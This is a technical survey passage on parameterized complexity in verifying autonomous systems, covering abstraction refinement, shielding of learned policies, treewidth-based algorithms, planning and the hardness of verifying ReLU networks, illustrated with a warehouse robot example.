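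So the number of priorities is no longer needed to explain why parity games are tractable, but it still matters in practice. One subroutine has a bound of order d^60 on its number of probes, where d is the number of unknowns. It is adapted from OpenAI's work on linear programming, which Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. With one unknown for each of 1,000 vertices, the bound is of order 10^180. For a game with eight priorities, the 2017 algorithm has a far better guarantee. Calude and colleagues also cite a practical comparison in which Zielonka's older recursive algorithm did best, even though its worst case is exponential.

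Lu and colleagues also allow k vertices at which chance picks the next edge. They replace one such vertex with an endpoint of unknown value x, solve the smaller game symbolically, and find the x that is consistent with the original odds. Each elimination roughly squares the running time, so the total is N^O(2^k) for a game of size N. This is polynomial for fixed k, but only an XP bound. If the objective is just to reach a given target and every random vertex is a fair coin toss, an older algorithm by Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen takes O(k · 2^k · (k log k + n)) steps and is FPT. For 160,000 vertices and ten coin tosses, that is about 1.6 billion steps.

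The robot would gain little from either method, since nearly every move risks hitting a shelf. Its game has up to 640,000 random vertices. This number would not matter without an opponent, because backward induction handles any number of random moves over a fixed horizon.

### What an abstraction preserves

When the list of states is too long, engineers build a smaller model called an over-approximation. Let S be the set of real states and let α assign each real state to a group. The groups are the states of the over-approximation. It has a transition from group a to group b whenever some real state in a has a transition to some real state in b. A group is initial if it contains an initial state and unsafe if it contains an unsafe one.

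Every real run then corresponds to a run of the abstraction, so if no abstract run reaches an unsafe group, no real run reaches an unsafe state. The converse fails because the abstraction can combine a transition into one member of a group with a transition out of another. An abstract counterexample may therefore be spurious, meaning that no real run matches it. For the same reason, a proof that the robot can do something in the abstraction may not hold for the real robot. If the over-approximation satisfies AG EF charger, the route to the charger may consist of transitions that the real robot cannot take in sequence.

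A bisimulation avoids both problems. It relates two states only if they have the same labels and every transition from either one is matched by a transition from the other, with the resulting states also related. Merging all related states gives the bisimulation quotient, which satisfies the same CTL, LTL and μ-calculus formulas as the original. Counting the interchangeable robots in each zone gives such a quotient if the labels do not distinguish the robots. Paige and Tarjan showed in 1987 how to compute the smallest quotient of a system whose states and transitions are explicitly listed. The time is proportional to the number of transitions times the logarithm of the number of states, which for the robot is about 22 million steps. But the algorithm requires that list, and real systems often have no two states that match exactly.

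For systems with measured quantities, Girard and Pappas (2007) relaxed the definition of bisimulation. Suppose each state has an output, such as the remaining charge. A relation between real and abstract states is an ε-approximate bisimulation if the outputs of related states differ by at most ε and every transition from either state can be matched by a transition from the other, so that the resulting states are also related. If the abstract charge never falls below 3 units and ε is 2, the real charge never falls below 1.

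| Finding on the abstraction | Over-approximation | Bisimulation quotient | ε-approximate bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run breaks the limit | true of the system | true of the system | true if every run keeps a margin of more than ε |
| Some run breaks the limit | possibly spurious | true of the system | true if the run breaks it by more than ε |
| A charger is always within reach | possibly false | true of the system | true up to a distance of ε |

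The definition requires the same ε at every step, however long the run. Rounding each move's battery drain does not meet this requirement, because the errors add up. Small errors in probabilities also add up. If each move's probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total, the chance of a violation within 60 moves can be off by as much as six percentage points.

### Refining the robot's map

Tools rarely start with a good grouping of states. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, the tool starts with a few coarse groups and splits them only where needed to rule out a spurious counterexample.

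Suppose the robot picks up a wide load in zone 1 and must never carry it into zone 40, where people walk. The zones lie in a row, each joined to the next, but the passage between zones 15 and 16 is too narrow for the load. The tool starts with four groups: zones 1–10, zones 11–20, zones 21–39, and zone 40. In the abstraction, the robot can go from each group to the next, so the checker reports a route to zone 40.

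The tool then replays this route on the real map. From zone 1 the robot can enter the second group but can get only as far as zone 15. The only way into the third group starts at zone 20, which the robot can't reach, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool splits the second group into zones 11–15 and zones 16–20. The abstraction has no transition between these two halves, and a second check proves the constraint with five groups instead of 40 zones. If the load had been narrow, the replay would have succeeded and the tool would have reported a real violation.

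Refinement always ends on a finite system because the tool can split groups only so many times, but it may end with almost as many groups as states. For example, the earlier rule for the battery constraint keeps the charge b at least as large as d, the number of moves to the charger. A tool that starts with only "stranded" and "everything else" may split off the states with one unit left, then those with two, and so on through 100 battery levels. If it tries the condition b ≥ d, it needs only two groups, and the rule never leads out of the group where b ≥ d, which is safe. Most of the skill in refinement is in finding conditions like this one.

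### Small abstractions are hard to find

Every safe system has an adequate abstraction with at most two groups, the reachable states and all the others. No transition leads from the first group to the second, and every unsafe state is in the second. The number of groups in the smallest adequate abstraction is therefore useless as a parameter. Finding those two groups also amounts to solving the original problem.

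The size of the abstraction is a more informative parameter if the tool has to build the groups from a given set of features. Suppose a state consists of many on-off features, and the abstraction keeps k of them. After a spurious counterexample, the tool has to separate the states where the replay got stuck from the states that have the next transition. Two states fall into different groups only if they differ in a feature that the abstraction keeps.

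Choosing k facts for this purpose is at least as hard as the W[2]-complete problem of placing k chargers. The reduction uses one fact for each zone. In the state where the replay got stuck, all facts are off. For every zone, there is a state that has the next transition and in which only the facts for that zone and its neighbours are on. A set of k facts separates the stuck state from all the others exactly when, for every zone, it includes the fact for that zone or for one of its neighbours. An FPT algorithm for choosing the facts would therefore imply FPT = W[2].

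Clarke and colleagues proved in 2003 that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a spurious counterexample is NP-hard, so their tool uses a heuristic. A poor choice of refinement increases the time and memory needed but does not make a completed proof wrong.

### Shielding a learned policy

A policy learned by trial and error may be a neural network far too large to verify. Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018, removes the need to verify the network. A monitor called a shield checks each action the policy chooses before it reaches the motors. The shield passes on the actions it classifies as safe and replaces any others with safe ones.

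We classify actions by solving a game on the abstraction. We start with all groups that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly remove any group in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until no more can be removed. An action is safe in a group if every transition it might cause stays inside the final set. With suitable bookkeeping, the computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions. For the robot's 160,000 states and four moves, the shield is a table of 640,000 yes-or-no entries, which fits in 80 kilobytes. The table's size and the proof don't depend on how many weights the policy has.

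The guarantee holds if the robot starts inside the final set and the abstraction includes every outcome that each action can have from every state in the group. The second requirement can make a coarse shield too strict. Suppose one group covers all charges from 10 to 19 units at a point 12 moves from the charger. With 19 units the robot could safely make a detour, but with 10 it cannot reach the charger. Because the abstraction merges these states, the shield has to treat the whole group as unsafe and keep the robot from entering it. Finer groups allow the robot more freedom but require a larger table.

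The shield must also account for every possible move of the environment, not only those of a typical or even an optimal opponent. Dorfman and Zwick give a two-vertex game in which the best reply to one optimal strategy of the opponent fails against another. Training against a single simulated worker can likewise produce a strategy that fails against other workers.

When moves have random outcomes, ruling out all risk may leave no action at all. Limiting only the risk of each action is unsafe because the risks add up. A 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 moves makes a violation more likely than not. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds information about risk to the state and uses it to restrict the actions. This keeps the total probability of a violation below a chosen limit, both during and after training, if the model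 of the safety-relevant dynamics is correct. The added information enlarges the state space, much as recording the amount spent does for a budget constraint.

A shield that only prevents violations would let the robot sit at its charger forever. If the robot must also keep delivering parcels, the game becomes a parity game. The shield then needs a winning strategy as well as the set of states from which the controller can win, because the robot could circle among those states forever without delivering anything. Dorfman and Zwick recall Friedmann's result that finding a winning strategy is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors, even if one already knows that the player wins from every vertex. The algorithm by Lu and colleagues returns optimal strategies as well as values, so since November 2026 such a shield has been computable in polynomial time when the abstraction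 has no random moves. Its bound is of order d^60, so the older algorithms are the realistic choice for now.

A shield also depends on correctly identifying the system's group. If the battery gauge can read up to two units too high, the robot may have 9 units left while the shield uses the entry for 11. To keep the guarantee, the shield can allow an action at a reading of 11 only if that action is safe at 9, 10 and 11 units.

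## Treewidth: splitting a problem along its graph

In most large problems, each part directly affects only a few others. We can draw this as a graph, with a vertex for each part and an edge between any two parts that interact. If removing a few vertices splits the graph into pieces, an algorithm can solve each piece once for every way of fixing the values of those vertices and then combine the results. Treewidth measures how many vertices have to be fixed at a time.

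### A map with seven zones

For example, a small warehouse might have zones that form three triangles in a row, ABC, BCD and CDE. Each triangle shares a side with the next, and every side is a passage between two zones. There are also two dead ends, F off E and G off D.

A tree decomposition groups the vertices of a graph into overlapping sets called bags and arranges the bags as the nodes of a tree. Every vertex must be in some bag, the two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. On this map, the bags ABC, BCD and CDE can form a chain, with EF and DG attached to CDE.

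The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree has treewidth 1, because each bag needs to hold only the two ends of one edge. A graph in which all n vertices are joined to each other has treewidth n − 1, because some bag has to contain them all. The seven-zone map has treewidth 2.

The third condition makes decompositions useful because it implies that the vertices shared by two neighbouring bags separate everything on one side of the tree from everything on the other. Here, every route from A or B to E, F or G passes through C or D.

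### Where the factor 2^treewidth comes from

Suppose a manager wants to close some zones for repairs tonight but must not close two neighbouring zones. Zones A to G need 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 6 hours of repairs, respectively. Which zones should the manager close to complete the most hours of repairs?

The algorithm starts at the ends of the tree. In the bag ABC, at most one zone can close. No other bag contains A, so we can decide A first and keep only the best total for each choice about B and C. These totals are 4 hours if both stay open (by closing A), 3 if B closes and 5 if C closes. Next we add D and decide B in the same way. The best totals for zones A to D are 4 hours if C and D both stay open, 5 if C closes and 8 if D closes. The bag CDE combines these totals with the two dead ends.

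| Closed zone in CDE | Hours in A to D | Hours in E | Hours in F | Hours in G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The best plan is to close C, F and G. Closing D looked best until the table took G into account.

A bag of w + 1 zones has 2^(w+1) possible sets of closed zones, so its table has at most that many rows. (This one has four rows instead of eight because all three zones are neighbours.) About n bags are enough for n zones, so the running time is 2^w times a polynomial in n. For 40 zones and treewidth 3, the tables have at most 640 rows in total, whereas the 40 zones have about a trillion subsets.

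The same method works for any constraint problem. Its primal graph has a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a constraint. If each variable has |D| possible values, the factor becomes |D|^w. When the values are true and false, the method decides satisfiability and can also count satisfying assignments. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) lists this counting problem as fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth.

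### Can the factor be smaller?

Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh showed that, under SETH, the tables for many problems are close to optimal, because no algorithm can reduce 2^w to, say, 1.9^w. SETH is now known to be false, but the algorithms that refuted it do not beat the tables, because their running time depends on the number of variables and not on the width. For a formula with a million variables and width 20, the tables have about 2 × 10^12 rows, while OpenAI's bound is around 2^970,000 if its hidden constant is 1.

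Weaker conjectures now support these bounds. In *The Primal Pathwidth SETH*, Lampis (2024) conjectured that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time (2 − ε)^p times a polynomial, where p is the pathwidth of the formula's primal graph. Pathwidth is defined like treewidth, except that the bags must form a chain. The treewidth version of the conjecture is even weaker, because every chain is a tree.

Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* that both would follow from the still-open conjecture that SAT with clauses of any length needs about 2^n time. The clique formula from earlier shows why. Splitting its long clauses raised the number of variables from 100 to about 380 million, but the pathwidth is still at most 101, because each bag can hold all 100 original variables and two of the new ones. An algorithm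 that took 1.9^p time would therefore solve the original formula in about 1.9^100 time, apart from polynomial factors.

The treewidth conjecture has independent support from k-SUM, the problem of choosing one number from each of k lists so that they add up to zero. The standard method takes about n^(k/2) time. In *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH*, Lampis (2025) proved that if the conjecture is false, a randomised algorithm solves k-SUM in time n^((1−δ)k/2) for some fixed δ > 0 and every large enough k.

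Researchers have since refuted the k-SUM hypothesis for odd k. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) lowered the exponent for k = 3 from 2 to 1.9992, and Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, lowered it for every odd k. But these results subtract only a small amount from each exponent. An algorithm would have to save a fixed fraction of the exponent as k grows to undermine the argument for the treewidth conjecture.

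The treewidth conjecture does not imply that |D|^w is always optimal. If two values play the same role in every constraint, an algorithm can merge them. For constraint problems that allow any list of permitted values for each variable and otherwise use only finite penalties, Greilhuber and colleagues give an algorithm whose base is the size of the largest set of values on which the available constraints can express "these two variables must differ". They prove that no smaller base is possible if the treewidth conjecture holds.

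Molter lists weaker bounds that still hold if we assume only FPT ≠ W[1]. No algorithm solves the repair problem (a version of independent set) or colouring with three colours in time 2^o(w) times a polynomial, provided the cutoff is computable. So under this assumption the running time must grow exponentially with treewidth, but the exact base is uncertain. The exact base makes little difference to a verifier, because at width 20, lowering it from 2 to 1.9 would make the tables less than three times smaller.

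### Finding a decomposition

The algorithm needs a decomposition, and finding the best one is hard. In *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound*, Bonnet (2024) proved that even approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), Bonnet also proved that computing treewidth exactly takes exponential time in the number of vertices. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues obtain a slightly weaker bound, which rules out time 2^O(n^(1−ε)).

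A rougher decomposition is easier to find. Ganian et al. cite a 2022 algorithm by Tuukka Korhonen that takes time 2^O(w) · n on a graph of treewidth w and returns a decomposition of width at most 2w + 1. A wider decomposition than necessary still gives a correct result, but it makes the tables larger. For a graph of treewidth 10, a table could grow from about 2,000 rows to about 4 million.

### Courcelle's theorem

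In 1990 Bruno Courcelle proved a theorem that covers a huge range of problems at once. It concerns monadic second-order logic, in which a formula can say "there is a vertex" and also "there is a set of vertices". For every formula φ in this logic and every k, an algorithm decides whether φ holds on a graph with n vertices and treewidth at most k in time

f(φ, k) · n.

This logic can express a safety constraint on a transition system, because the system is safe exactly when some set of states contains every initial state, contains no violating state, and has no transition leading out of it. *On Modal μ-Calculus over Finite Graphs with Bounded Strongly Connected Components* (2010) recalls that the theorem also gives linear-time model checking for the whole μ-calculus when the treewidth is bounded.

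But the function f can grow extremely fast. The proof turns the formula into an automaton that reads the decomposition from the leaves to the root. Each time the formula switches between "there is" and "for all", the construction may need a new, exponentially larger automaton whose states are sets of the previous automaton's states. An automaton with three states can grow to 8 states, then 256, then about 10^77. Markus Frick and Martin Grohe proved in 2004 that no algorithm can avoid towers of exponentials like this for all formulas unless P = NP, even on trees.

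This makes the theorem useful mainly for classifying problems. It quickly shows that a problem is FPT, but getting an algorithm that runs in practice still requires designing tables like the one above, which record only what the particular problem needs.

### Treewidth of which graph?

Several graphs can describe the same robot, and their treewidths can be very different. The warehouse map may be nearly a tree, but the state graph, whose vertices record battery and damage as well as the zone, usually isn't.

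Suppose the robot shuttles between two zones. Each move drains one unit of battery and may add one point of damage. The states it can reach after u harmless moves and v damaging ones form a grid, with u along one side and v along the other. With 100 battery levels and 20 damage levels, the state graph contains an 80 by 20 grid. A grid's treewidth is the length of its shorter side, so the state graph has treewidth at least 20, even if the map is a single passage.

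Backward marking already checks a listed system for violations in linear time, so treewidth adds little there. It helps with harder questions, such as which states the robot can reach a charger from with probability one. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (Chatterjee and Łącki, 2013) studies this question and a related one, how to find all maximal end-components, which are regions where the controller can stay forever and reach every state from every other.

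For the first question, the answer is the largest set Q of states with two properties: every state in Q has a path to the target inside Q, and no random move leads out of Q. The algorithm works through the decomposition as before. For each bag, it tries every possibility for which of the bag's states are in Q, which gives the factor 2^k for treewidth k. For each possibility, it also records which of those states can reach each other. The total time for n states is

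O(n · k^2.38 · 2^k).

A second algorithm takes O(m · log n · k) for m transitions, which has no exponential factor. The best earlier bound for such graphs was O(n · k · √(nk)). With a million states and treewidth 3, the first algorithm's bound gives about 110 million steps and the earlier bound gives 5.2 billion. For the robot's 160,000 states, even if the treewidth were exactly 20, the first algorithm would need about 2 × 10^14 steps, far more than a general method that ignores treewidth. The second algorithm would still be about three times faster than the general method.

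Chatterjee and Łącki also show how to update the answer when an engineer removes some of the controller's choices. Each removal takes O(k · log n) time on average when the treewidth is constant, whereas earlier methods took linear time. Adding choices is harder because new edges can raise the treewidth and invalidate the decomposition.

Computing the exact probability that a fixed policy violates a constraint over an unlimited horizon requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state. In *Faster Algorithms for Quantitative Analysis of Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) solve such systems in time O((n + m) · t²), where n is the number of states, m is the number of transitions and t is the width of a given tree decomposition. With a million states, six million transitions and width 6, that is about 250 million steps,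 while standard elimination on a full table of equations takes about 10^18.

To find the best policy, they repeat this calculation, switching to better actions after each round. The number of rounds can be exponential in theory but is usually small. On low-treewidth models obtained from DaCapo, a suite of Java programs, their method was at least ten times faster than established ones, including the model checkers PRISM and Storm. They chose these models for their low treewidth, so the speedup may not hold for others.

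Jan Obdržálek showed in 2003 that parity games can be solved in polynomial time on graphs of bounded treewidth. *Time and Parallelizability Results for Parity Games* (2011) explains that a system of treewidth k and a μ-calculus formula with m subformulas give a parity game of treewidth at most k · m. For example, a system of treewidth 3 and a formula with six subformulas can give a game of treewidth 18. The algorithm by Lu and colleagues now guarantees polynomial time on every graph, but its exponents are so large that low treewidth can still be worth using.

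### How large treewidth is in programs

Software is the best-documented source of graphs with low treewidth. A control-flow graph has a vertex for each point in a program and an edge for each possible jump between points. Chatterjee and Łącki cite a result that the control-flow graphs of programs without goto statements have treewidth at most 3 in Pascal and at most 6 in C. These graphs are tree-like because loops and branches nest inside each other, and a compiler can read a decomposition from the nesting in linear time. Asadi and colleagues cite experiments that also found low treewidth in Java, Ada and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs.

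However, a control-flow graph omits the values of the program's variables. If a state also records one of 100 battery levels, we can get a decomposition of the state graph by replacing each program point in a bag with its 100 copies. A bag of seven points then becomes a bag of 700 states. This gives only an upper limit on the state graph's treewidth, but we can't assume that treewidth is 6 just because the program's is.

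Graphs without any such structure tend to have high treewidth, and even sparse graphs can. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* cites the result that treewidth grows in proportion to the number of vertices in random graphs with enough edges to have a giant connected component, which requires an average of only slightly more than one neighbour per vertex.

### Causal graphs

A planning problem described by its variables has a causal graph, with an edge from u to v if some action that changes v also depends on or changes u. This graph is small even when the state graph is exponentially large. Low treewidth in the causal graph isn't enough on its own to let us plan for each variable almost separately.

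Consider a row of 30 dials, each with positions 0, 1 and 2 and all starting at 0. The first dial turns freely, one position at a time. Every other dial can move between 0 and 1, or between 1 and 2, only when the dial before it is in a certain position:

- from 0 to 1, or from 2 to 1, when the previous dial is at 2
- from 1 to 2, or from 1 to 0, when the previous dial is at 0

The causal graph is a path, with treewidth 1. Turning the last dial from 0 to 2 takes two changes, and the dial before it must go to 2 and back to 0, which takes four. The number doubles again with each earlier dial, so the first dial turns 2^30 times and the whole plan has about 2.1 billion actions. Omer Giménez and Anders Jonsson proved in 2009 that planning on path-shaped causal graphs is NP-hard even when each variable has only five values.

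A planning problem whose graph is a star can also be hard if the plan must be short. The robot's position affects every parcel, but no parcel affects another, so the graph is a star with position at its centre, and its treewidth is 1. Deciding whether the robot can make 20 deliveries in a given number of moves is still a form of the travelling salesman problem.

In both examples, at least one variable changes many times. Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak showed in 2006 that planning becomes tractable if the causal graph has low treewidth w and some plan changes each variable at most δ times, for small δ. Their approach, factored planning, treats a variable's whole history (which actions change it, and when) as a single value. Two histories are compatible if each variable has the value that the other's actions need when those actions happen. Only neighbours in the causal graph need this check,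 so the tables from the repair problem work again, with histories in place of "open" and "closed".

For 30 variables that change at most twice each, a plan needs at most 60 time slots. If four actions can change each variable, each has about 29,000 possible histories. On a path-shaped graph each bag holds two variables, so a table has at most about 820 million rows, which is large but feasible. If each variable can change five times, it has about 6 × 10^11 histories, and the method becomes impractical. The exponent is about δ · (w + 1), so the method runs in XP time for the two parameters together. It suits a start-up procedure in which each valve opens and closes once, but not the robot, whose position and battery level can change 60 times between charges.

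Easy cases can still help with harder problems. Bäckström and colleagues describe how planners simplify a problem until it falls into a tractable class, solve the simplified version and use the answer to guide the search. Malte Helmert's 2004 planner, for example, combines estimates from such subproblems.

### Checking a log against a procedure

Organisations often specify work as a hierarchy. "Deliver the parcel" breaks down into collecting, carrying and handing over the parcel, and each of these breaks down further until only single actions are left. Planning researchers call this a hierarchical task network. A task may break down in several ways, and the order of its parts may be only partly fixed.

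An auditor with a log of a robot's actions may want to check whether the robot followed the procedure, a problem called plan verification. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, as well as the related questions of whether any valid plan exists and whether the tasks can lead to a given state.

Plan verification is NP-complete even when every task is a single action, the network consists of separate chains, there are only two kinds of action, and no action has preconditions or effects. The graph of such a network has treewidth 1. The difficulty is matching the log to the tasks. If one chain requires the actions a, b and another requires b, a, the log a, b, b, a is valid, but a, a, b, b isn't. With many long chains, each entry in the log could belong to any of several tasks. Deciding whether a plan exists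 is also NP-complete on separate chains, even with five kinds of action and four reachable states.

The number of chains is a better parameter than treewidth. An algorithm can record how far each chain has progressed and just count the tasks that have no ordering constraints. Three chains of 20 tasks have 9,261 combinations of progress, but ten such chains have about 1.7 × 10^13. Tracking progress this way puts plan verification in XP. Brand and colleagues show that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of chains, so an FPT algorithm is unlikely.

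They do find an FPT algorithm for the vertex cover number, which here is the size of the smallest set of tasks that includes at least one task from every ordering constraint. The algorithm tries every order of these key tasks. For each order, it matches each log entry in turn to a task whose predecessors are finished, giving priority to tasks that must come before the next key task. Five key tasks have only 120 orders, however many other tasks there are. When the question is whether a plan exists or which states are reachable, the number of reachable states must also be a parameter.

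Tasks that still need breaking down add work because the algorithm has to go through the possible breakdowns. With two such tasks, three ways to break down each task, at most two parts per breakdown and two levels, there are at most 3^6 = 729 fully specified networks. To keep the problem polynomial, Brand and colleagues limit the number of these tasks, the size of each breakdown and the number of levels. They prove that if any one of these three is unlimited, deciding whether a plan exists can be NP-hard even when the actions are in a single fixed order.

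An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by designing its logs so that each entry names its task as well as its action. The auditor then has no matching to do and only has to check the order, the preconditions and the breakdowns, which takes polynomial time.

### A neural network's own graph

A neural network is also a graph, with units as vertices and connections as edges. Ganian et al. prove that its treewidth can replace its width as a parameter in their FPT results for training quantized networks. This is an improvement because the treewidth of a network with hidden units is at most twice its width and can be far smaller. If hidden layers of 1,000 units alternate with layers of five, the width is 1,000 but the treewidth is at most about 10, because each bag needs only one unit from a wide layer and the narrow layers on either side of it.

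The proof is difficult because a unit may have thousands of incoming connections with nonzero weights, too many for a table to track. Ganian et al. show that if any suitable network exists, there is also one in which the number of active connections into each unit is bounded in terms of the parameters. The algorithm therefore only has to search for such networks.

These results are about training, not verification. Training searches for weights that fit given examples, whereas verification checks whether a network with fixed weights satisfies a constraint on every input in a set. A fast training algorithm may therefore find a network that fits its examples but violates a safety constraint on another input.

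Tables can in principle verify a fully quantized network as well. For each unit in a bag, they would record its value or the sum of its inputs so far. With 4-bit numbers, a hidden unit has nine possible values, so a layer of ten units has about 3.5 billion combinations. This would be a poor method for the robot's controller, because four 4-bit readings have only 65,536 combinations and a checker could try them all. Real-valued units have infinitely many possible values, so a finite table would need some other way to describe them.

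Dense layers make the tables larger still. Suppose two neighbouring layers have r units each, and every unit in one is connected to every unit in the other. If we pair r − 1 units from the first layer with r − 1 from the second and merge each pair into one vertex, the merged vertices and the two leftover units are all connected to each other. These r + 1 vertices form a complete graph, which has treewidth r. Merging the two ends of an edge never raises treewidth, so the original layers have treewidth at least r. That is at least 10 for the robot's two hidden layers of ten units, and at least 1,000 for two layers of 1,000 units, where a table with even two possibilities per unit could need 2^1000 rows.

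## Input dimension and depth of a neural network

Wide dense layers rule out tables over the network's own graph, but a checker can still go through each region where a ReLU network is linear if the network has few enough inputs and layers.

Let d be the number of inputs and ℓ the number of layers. The first ℓ − 1 layers are hidden, with up to n units each, and the last layer only takes a weighted sum. The robot's controller has d = 4, ℓ = 3 and n = 10. Verification means checking whether every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. Its core case is positivity, which means checking whether any input at all gives an output above zero. If we subtract 0.5 from the controller's output, an input with a positive output breaks the speed limit of half a metre per second.

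### Counting the regions

A unit in the first hidden layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input, w holds the unit's weights and b is a constant called its bias. The inputs with w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line when the input dimension d is 2 and a plane when d is 3. The unit outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane and a linear function of x on the other. A two-layer network with n hidden units therefore divides its input space with n hyperplanes, and the network is linear on each region between them.

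With two inputs, each new line crosses the earlier lines at most once each, so the i-th line adds at most i regions. A hundred lines make at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. In general, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n hyperplanes. For 100 units and ten inputs, that is about 2 × 10^13. It is still far below 2^100, the number of ways to switch 100 units on or off, because most combinations never occur when there are so few inputs. For fixed d, the sum grows roughly as n^d / d!.

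### Going through the regions

Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that processes the hidden layers in order. It starts with a single region, the whole input space. Within each region, the value that reaches a unit in the next layer is a linear function of the input x, so each unit adds one hyperplane. The algorithm lists the pieces that these hyperplanes cut the region into and uses linear programming to discard any that are empty or flat. For each remaining piece, it sets the units that are off to zero and computes the linear function that the next layer receives.

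For each final region, a linear program finds the highest output on the part inside X. There are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, so the method's total running time is at most about that number times a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

For example, suppose a network sets the speed to max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3), where x is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The network has three regions, with a speed of 0 below one metre, x − 1 between one and three metres, and 2 beyond that. If X contains distances up to 1.4 metres, the highest speed is 0.4 and the limit of 0.5 holds. If X goes up to two metres, the linear program for the middle region returns a violation at x = 2, where the speed is 1.

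The table gives the largest possible number of regions for several networks.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's controller | 4 | 2 of 10 units | 148,996 |
| A larger controller | 5 | 1 of 100 units | 79 million |
| The same with a second hidden layer | 5 | 2 of 100 units | 6.3 × 10^15 |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 6 of 50 units | 1.8 × 10^38 |
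| A classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1 of 100 units | 1.3 × 10^30 |

At a millisecond per region, verifying the robot's controller takes two and a half minutes and verifying the larger controller takes 22 hours. Adding a second hidden layer to the larger controller raises its time to about 200,000 years. Having only five inputs therefore makes verification tractable only if the network is also shallow.

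The image classifier has more inputs than hidden units, so all 2^100 on-off combinations of its units can occur, and adding pixels doesn't increase that number. For such a network, the number of units predicts verification effort better than the number of inputs does, and verification tools branch on units rather than inputs.

These figures are upper limits for the whole input space. A small X may intersect far fewer regions, and a trained network may have fewer regions overall. But Froese and colleagues point out that nobody knows which natural assumptions would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

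### Hiding a clique in a two-layer network

The enumeration algorithm puts positivity in XP for any fixed number of layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Open Problem* whether problems like positivity are FPT in d. Their later paper shows that positivity is W[1]-hard in d even for two layers, so it is not FPT in d unless FPT = W[1].

The proof starts from multicoloured clique, the version that picks one guest from each of k groups. The network has one input per group, whose value selects a guest from that group. For example, the guests in three groups of two could be numbered 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21.

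Three hidden units form a narrow spike for each guest. For guest 4, the spike has height 1 when the second input is 4 and falls to zero when that input is off by 1/8. Three more units form a ridge for each pair of friends from different groups. If guests 2 and 4 are friends, the ridge has height 1 where the first two inputs add up to 6 and falls to zero when the sum is off by 1/4.

The guest numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. If the guests were instead numbered 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other, a friendship between 1 and 4 would create a ridge at 5, and guests 2 and 3 would also be on it, even if they were strangers, because their numbers also add up to 5.

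The output is the sum of the spikes and ridges. Each input can be on at most one spike and each pair of inputs on at most one ridge, so the total is at most k + k(k − 1)/2, which is 6 for three groups. It reaches 6 exactly when the three inputs select three mutual friends. If no such trio exists, at least one of the six contributions is zero whatever the inputs are, so the total is at most 5. Subtracting 5 from the output gives a network that can produce a positive output exactly when the clique exists.

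The number of inputs is k, so an FPT algorithm for positivity would give one for clique. The network's weights are small, and each hidden unit uses only one or two inputs, so training networks to have small, sparse weights does not remove the difficulty.

### More layers

Froese and colleagues prove that positivity for ℓ layers is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the input dimension d, so each added layer raises this lower bound by one level of the W-hierarchy. A three-layer network, for instance, can encode the W[2]-complete problem of placing k chargers to cover every zone.

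This network has one input for each charger, and the input's value is a zone number. The first hidden layer builds spikes that detect which zone each input selects. The second hidden layer has two units for each zone, which add up the spikes for that zone and its neighbours and cap the sum at 1. The output is the total of these capped sums minus 39, so with 40 zones it can be positive only if every zone has some coverage. Each further layer can evaluate another level of ANDs or ORs.

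Depth can also make verification hard when d is constant. Positivity is NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. The proof packs all k choices into the digits of one number. Suppose the zones are numbered 0 to 39 and there are three chargers. The input 12,345 equals 7 · 1,600 + 28 · 40 + 25, so it stands for zones 7, 28 and 25. One hidden layer extracts the 7 by counting how many times 1,600 fits into the number, the next extracts the 28, and so on. Later layers check coverage.

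This construction uses about one layer per choice, so the number of layers ℓ depends only on k and the level of the hierarchy. Positivity with one input is therefore W[t]-hard in ℓ for every t, so limiting the depth alone or the input dimension alone does not make verification fixed-parameter tractable.

Positivity for two-layer networks is in W[P], but Froese and colleagues could not place it in any W[t], so its exact level in the W-hierarchy is unknown. For three-layer networks, it is not known whether the problem is even in W[P].

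### Is enumeration the best possible method?

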